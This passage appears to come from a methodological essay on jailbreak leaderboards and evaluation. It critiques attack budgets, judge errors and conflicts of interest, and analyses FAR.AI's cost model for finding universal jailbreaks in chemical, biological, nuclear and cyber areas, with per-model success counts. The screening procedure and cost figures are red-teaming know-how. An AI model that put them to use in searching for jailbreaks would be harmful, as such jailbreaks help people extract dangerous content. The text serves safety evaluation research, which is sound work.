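None of the three leaderboards that rank attacks gives every attack the same budget. JailbreakBench helps by reporting the average number of target calls and tokens per success, but an average can't replace a curve of success rate against budget. The top entry on any of these leaderboards may therefore not be the best attack for a fixed number of calls.

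*Jailbreak Foundry* keeps each paper's settings to reproduce published attacks, and it reports token use alongside success rates. Its software also saves the configuration, cost and a trace of each sample, which is most of what someone would need to analyze the results independently. One weakness is that GPT-4o judges all the responses and is also one of the ten targets.

The unequal budgets matter most when *Jailbreak Foundry* compares types of search. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses averaged 71.5% success, and attacks that sample many candidates averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with averages of 26.8% and 50.9%. The study suggests that some targets' refusals give an attack less information. That may be right, but the two groups also differ in their budgets and in how they present the request, so the averages don't isolate the value of feedback.

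The same results show why a model shouldn't be reduced to one number, since an average can hide the attacks that work best against it. The 30 attacks had an average success rate of 29.5% against GPT-5.1, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 94%. Against gpt-oss-120b the average was only 9%, yet one attack succeeded on 82% of requests.

Leaderboards that rank models avoid unequal attack budgets if every model faces the same attacks, but their designers still have to choose a number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests by an AI security company, reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail on a single attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the figures in November 2026 were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

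A persistent attacker could do much better, but these figures don't show by how much. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts per request against GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on anywhere from 1.4% to about 51% of requests, depending on how the chance of success varies between requests. Publishing success rates at 10 and 50 attempts would narrow this range.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced another ranking of models on December 1, 2026. The ranking combines four public tests with a new one that applies common attack techniques, and models earn credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. This helps people choose a model, since one that refuses everything would be safe but useless. It also means that a high overall score isn't necessarily evidence of strong resistance to jailbreaks.

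### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues ask how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a risk area. They use 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a single success because someone can reuse it on new requests without searching again.

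They start with 67 attack components, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose 500. Each combination then went through three stages, with separate results for every model and risk area:

1. Try it on 8 requests and continue if it succeeds on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 different requests and again continue if it succeeds on at least half.
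3. Try it on all 72 requests and call it universal if it succeeds on at least 75%.

The first stage takes 60,000 trials per model, counting all five areas, whereas testing every combination on every request would take 540,000. These are the results for the four newest models in the study:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
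|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

According to the report, the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. That comparison understates the expert's advantage, because random search had twice as many tries. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratio was about 26.

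The $58 and $278 are averages: the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This is the same calculation as calls per success, so it includes the failures. But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also model someone who tests random combinations one at a time, first on 8 requests and then, if the combination looks promising, on 103 in total. The expected cost is

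c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here, c is the average price of one trial, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. R is a penalty for successful combinations that resemble each other. Suppose a trial costs 5 cents, 10% of the combinations pass the first check, 20 of 1,000 are expected to pass both, and R is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 trials per combination and goes through 50 combinations, which costs about $44, or $66 with the penalty.

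The penalty is questionable for this attacker. If 20 of 1,000 combinations work and the attacker draws at random, finding one that works takes about 50 draws on average, whether or not the 20 are similar. Similarity would matter more to a developer, who might be able to block all 20 with one patch.

The two cost measures can also rank risk areas differently. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists a cost of $24 for cyber attacks with Grok 4.5 and calls this the model's weakest area. But the modelled attacker would pay $206 in that area, more than in the chemical, nuclear or explosives areas. Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both measures, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the ranking of the risk areas.

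### When no jailbreak turns up

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W would be close to zero and the formula would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead set W to 3, because zero successes in 1,000 random tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would need to try 333 combinations on average to find one that works.

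This is a lower bound on the average cost, so an individual attacker could spend less. With a success rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak among the first 100 combinations. The bound also applies only to random search with these components, and a different kind of attack might cost much less.

The published value of $14,200 is hard to reconcile with the formula. It is the same for all the models, although their prices differ, and whether or not the attacker does the quick first check. If almost nothing passes that check, doing it should reduce the cost to about 8/103 of the unscreened figure, or roughly $1,100. The launch post's claim of a more than hundredfold gap also compares an average, $58 for Grok 4.5, with a bound from the modelled attacker. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol yielded a universal jailbreak in 1,500 combinations, which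 is strong evidence that they resisted these attacks much better, but the size of the gap in dollars is uncertain.

Judging errors may also affect the counts. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three automatic checks. In a sample of 600 responses, this rule missed 23.6% of the real successes and accepted 2.3% of the failures. At those error rates, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to have an expected measured rate of 75%. In biology, the checks missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect attack would have an expected measured rate of only 67%.

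This might help explain why no combination was universal in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Error rates probably vary between attacks, and the biology estimate comes from only 60 real successes. Still, the zeros in biology are weaker evidence of safety than the zeros in other domains.

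Test conditions differed slightly between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium reasoning level in the first stage, while the others used a high one. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain why those two did best. The limit on response length also ranged from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens, but truncation may have affected fewer than 0.1% of responses under the lower limit.

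The study's most important restriction is that it leaves out attacks that adapt to the target. Every combination is fixed in advance, and even follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, but considered them too expensive to run across so many requests and combinations. The ranking therefore shows which models fail against readily available attacks, but not how well the two best models would withstand a determined expert, which is why the launch post calls the leaderboard a floor.

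### Competitions on hidden problems

A competition can prevent some problems that a reporting record only reveals. In the SAT Competition, a long-running contest for programs that solve the satisfiability problem, the organisers run every submitted program on the same machines with the same time limit. Entrants don't know which test problems the organisers will select. The tuning competition described earlier also gave every program the same tuning budget.

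A jailbreak competition could work similarly. The organisers would place a server between each attack and the target to count every call and stop the attack at the limit. They would choose new requests after the submission deadline and use a final judge that no entrant had seen. Entrants could include their own attacker model and search judge, but the programs would run offline so that they couldn't use uncounted computation or send the requests to anyone.

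This works best with open target models. If the target is a commercial model, its provider receives every request and could train on it, so the set stays hidden for only one round. Even with open models, the organisers should retire the requests after each competition and share them with everyone allowed to see the full log. Otherwise outsiders can't check for duplicates or harmless requests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't be trained on them, but this means outsiders can't inspect them either.

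Competitions are also expensive to run. Testing ten attacks against five targets, with 100 calls for each of 200 requests, takes a million target calls. At one cent per call, that is $10,000 before paying for attacker models, judges and human labels. The organisers could reduce this by eliminating the weakest attacks after a first round, if that round is long enough not to penalise attacks that start slowly.

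### Who writes the rules

He et al. designed the Fair ASR protocol and used it to evaluate their own attack, ReCode, which did very well. This doesn't make the result wrong, and anyone can rerun the experiment from the published rules. But an independent team might have counted resources differently, for example by including the work of writing ReCode's templates.

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the attack's developers run the comparison. If that isn't possible, the developers can fix the protocol before they start work on their attack, ask rival developers to approve the settings used for their own attacks, and report results in at least one unit that the new attack wasn't designed to minimise. Leaderboard organisers can list their own attack without ranking it.

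Organisations that rank models can have conflicts of interest too. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says it conducts pre-deployment tests for many leading developers. Its leaderboard ranks models from some of the largest of these. There is no sign that this influenced the results, and experience with the companies' safeguards may have improved the tests. The leaderboard should still state which of the ranked companies FAR.AI works with and who pays for the work.

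Leaderboards also go out of date quickly, because new model versions come out often and a result for one is poor evidence about the next. Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models in the week of June 29, 2026, and by the week of July 13 three of them had successors to test. Expert-chosen combinations found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

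FAR.AI promises to add new models to its leaderboard and to revise its attacks as techniques improve. But if newer models face stronger attacks than older ones did, their scores may look worse even when their safeguards are better. FAR.AI should keep running the old attack pool alongside the new one for a while, or rerun the older models on the new pool.

Once a developer withdraws a model, testers can't rerun old attacks or try new ones on it, though new judges can still score the saved responses. The model's entry should stay in the historical table with a date but drop out of the current ranking. Including at least one open model in every edition gives later testers a fixed target for comparing old and new attacks.

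### Getting authors to comply

Beyer and colleagues want mandatory reviewer guidelines that make it harder to publish papers with weak evaluations. The history of operations research supports making the guidelines mandatory, since experienced referees were still complaining about the same defects after decades of voluntary ones. But it doesn't show that mandatory guidelines would work, because reviewers may lack the time or knowledge to apply them.

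The main objection is again the cost to university groups. Cost is a good reason not to require every paper to test hundreds of requests on several commercial models, but a weak reason not to require a record of model versions, request identifiers, settings, call counts and per-request results. Keeping that record takes almost no extra computation if the software saves the data from the start. Confidence intervals and paired tests take seconds to compute. Human labels take more work but are still manageable. The expensive parts are testing more requests, testing more targets and carefully tuning rival attacks.

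Reporting requirements should depend on what a paper claims. Demanding a success-budget curve from a paper that only shows a weakness exists would be wasteful. A paper that introduces a new idea could test it on 50 requests and describe the result as preliminary. A paper that claims its attack beats existing attacks should have to provide the full record and run those attacks at the same budgets.

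Johnson warns that experimenters can get stuck in an endless loop, partly because referees ask for more experiments than necessary. A checklist tied to the paper's claim could limit such requests and help reviewers find omissions. Reviewers could begin by requiring a text-free log with every ranking of attacks. The log takes little work to produce, reveals no working jailbreak, and lets other researchers correct many mistakes without repeating the experiment.
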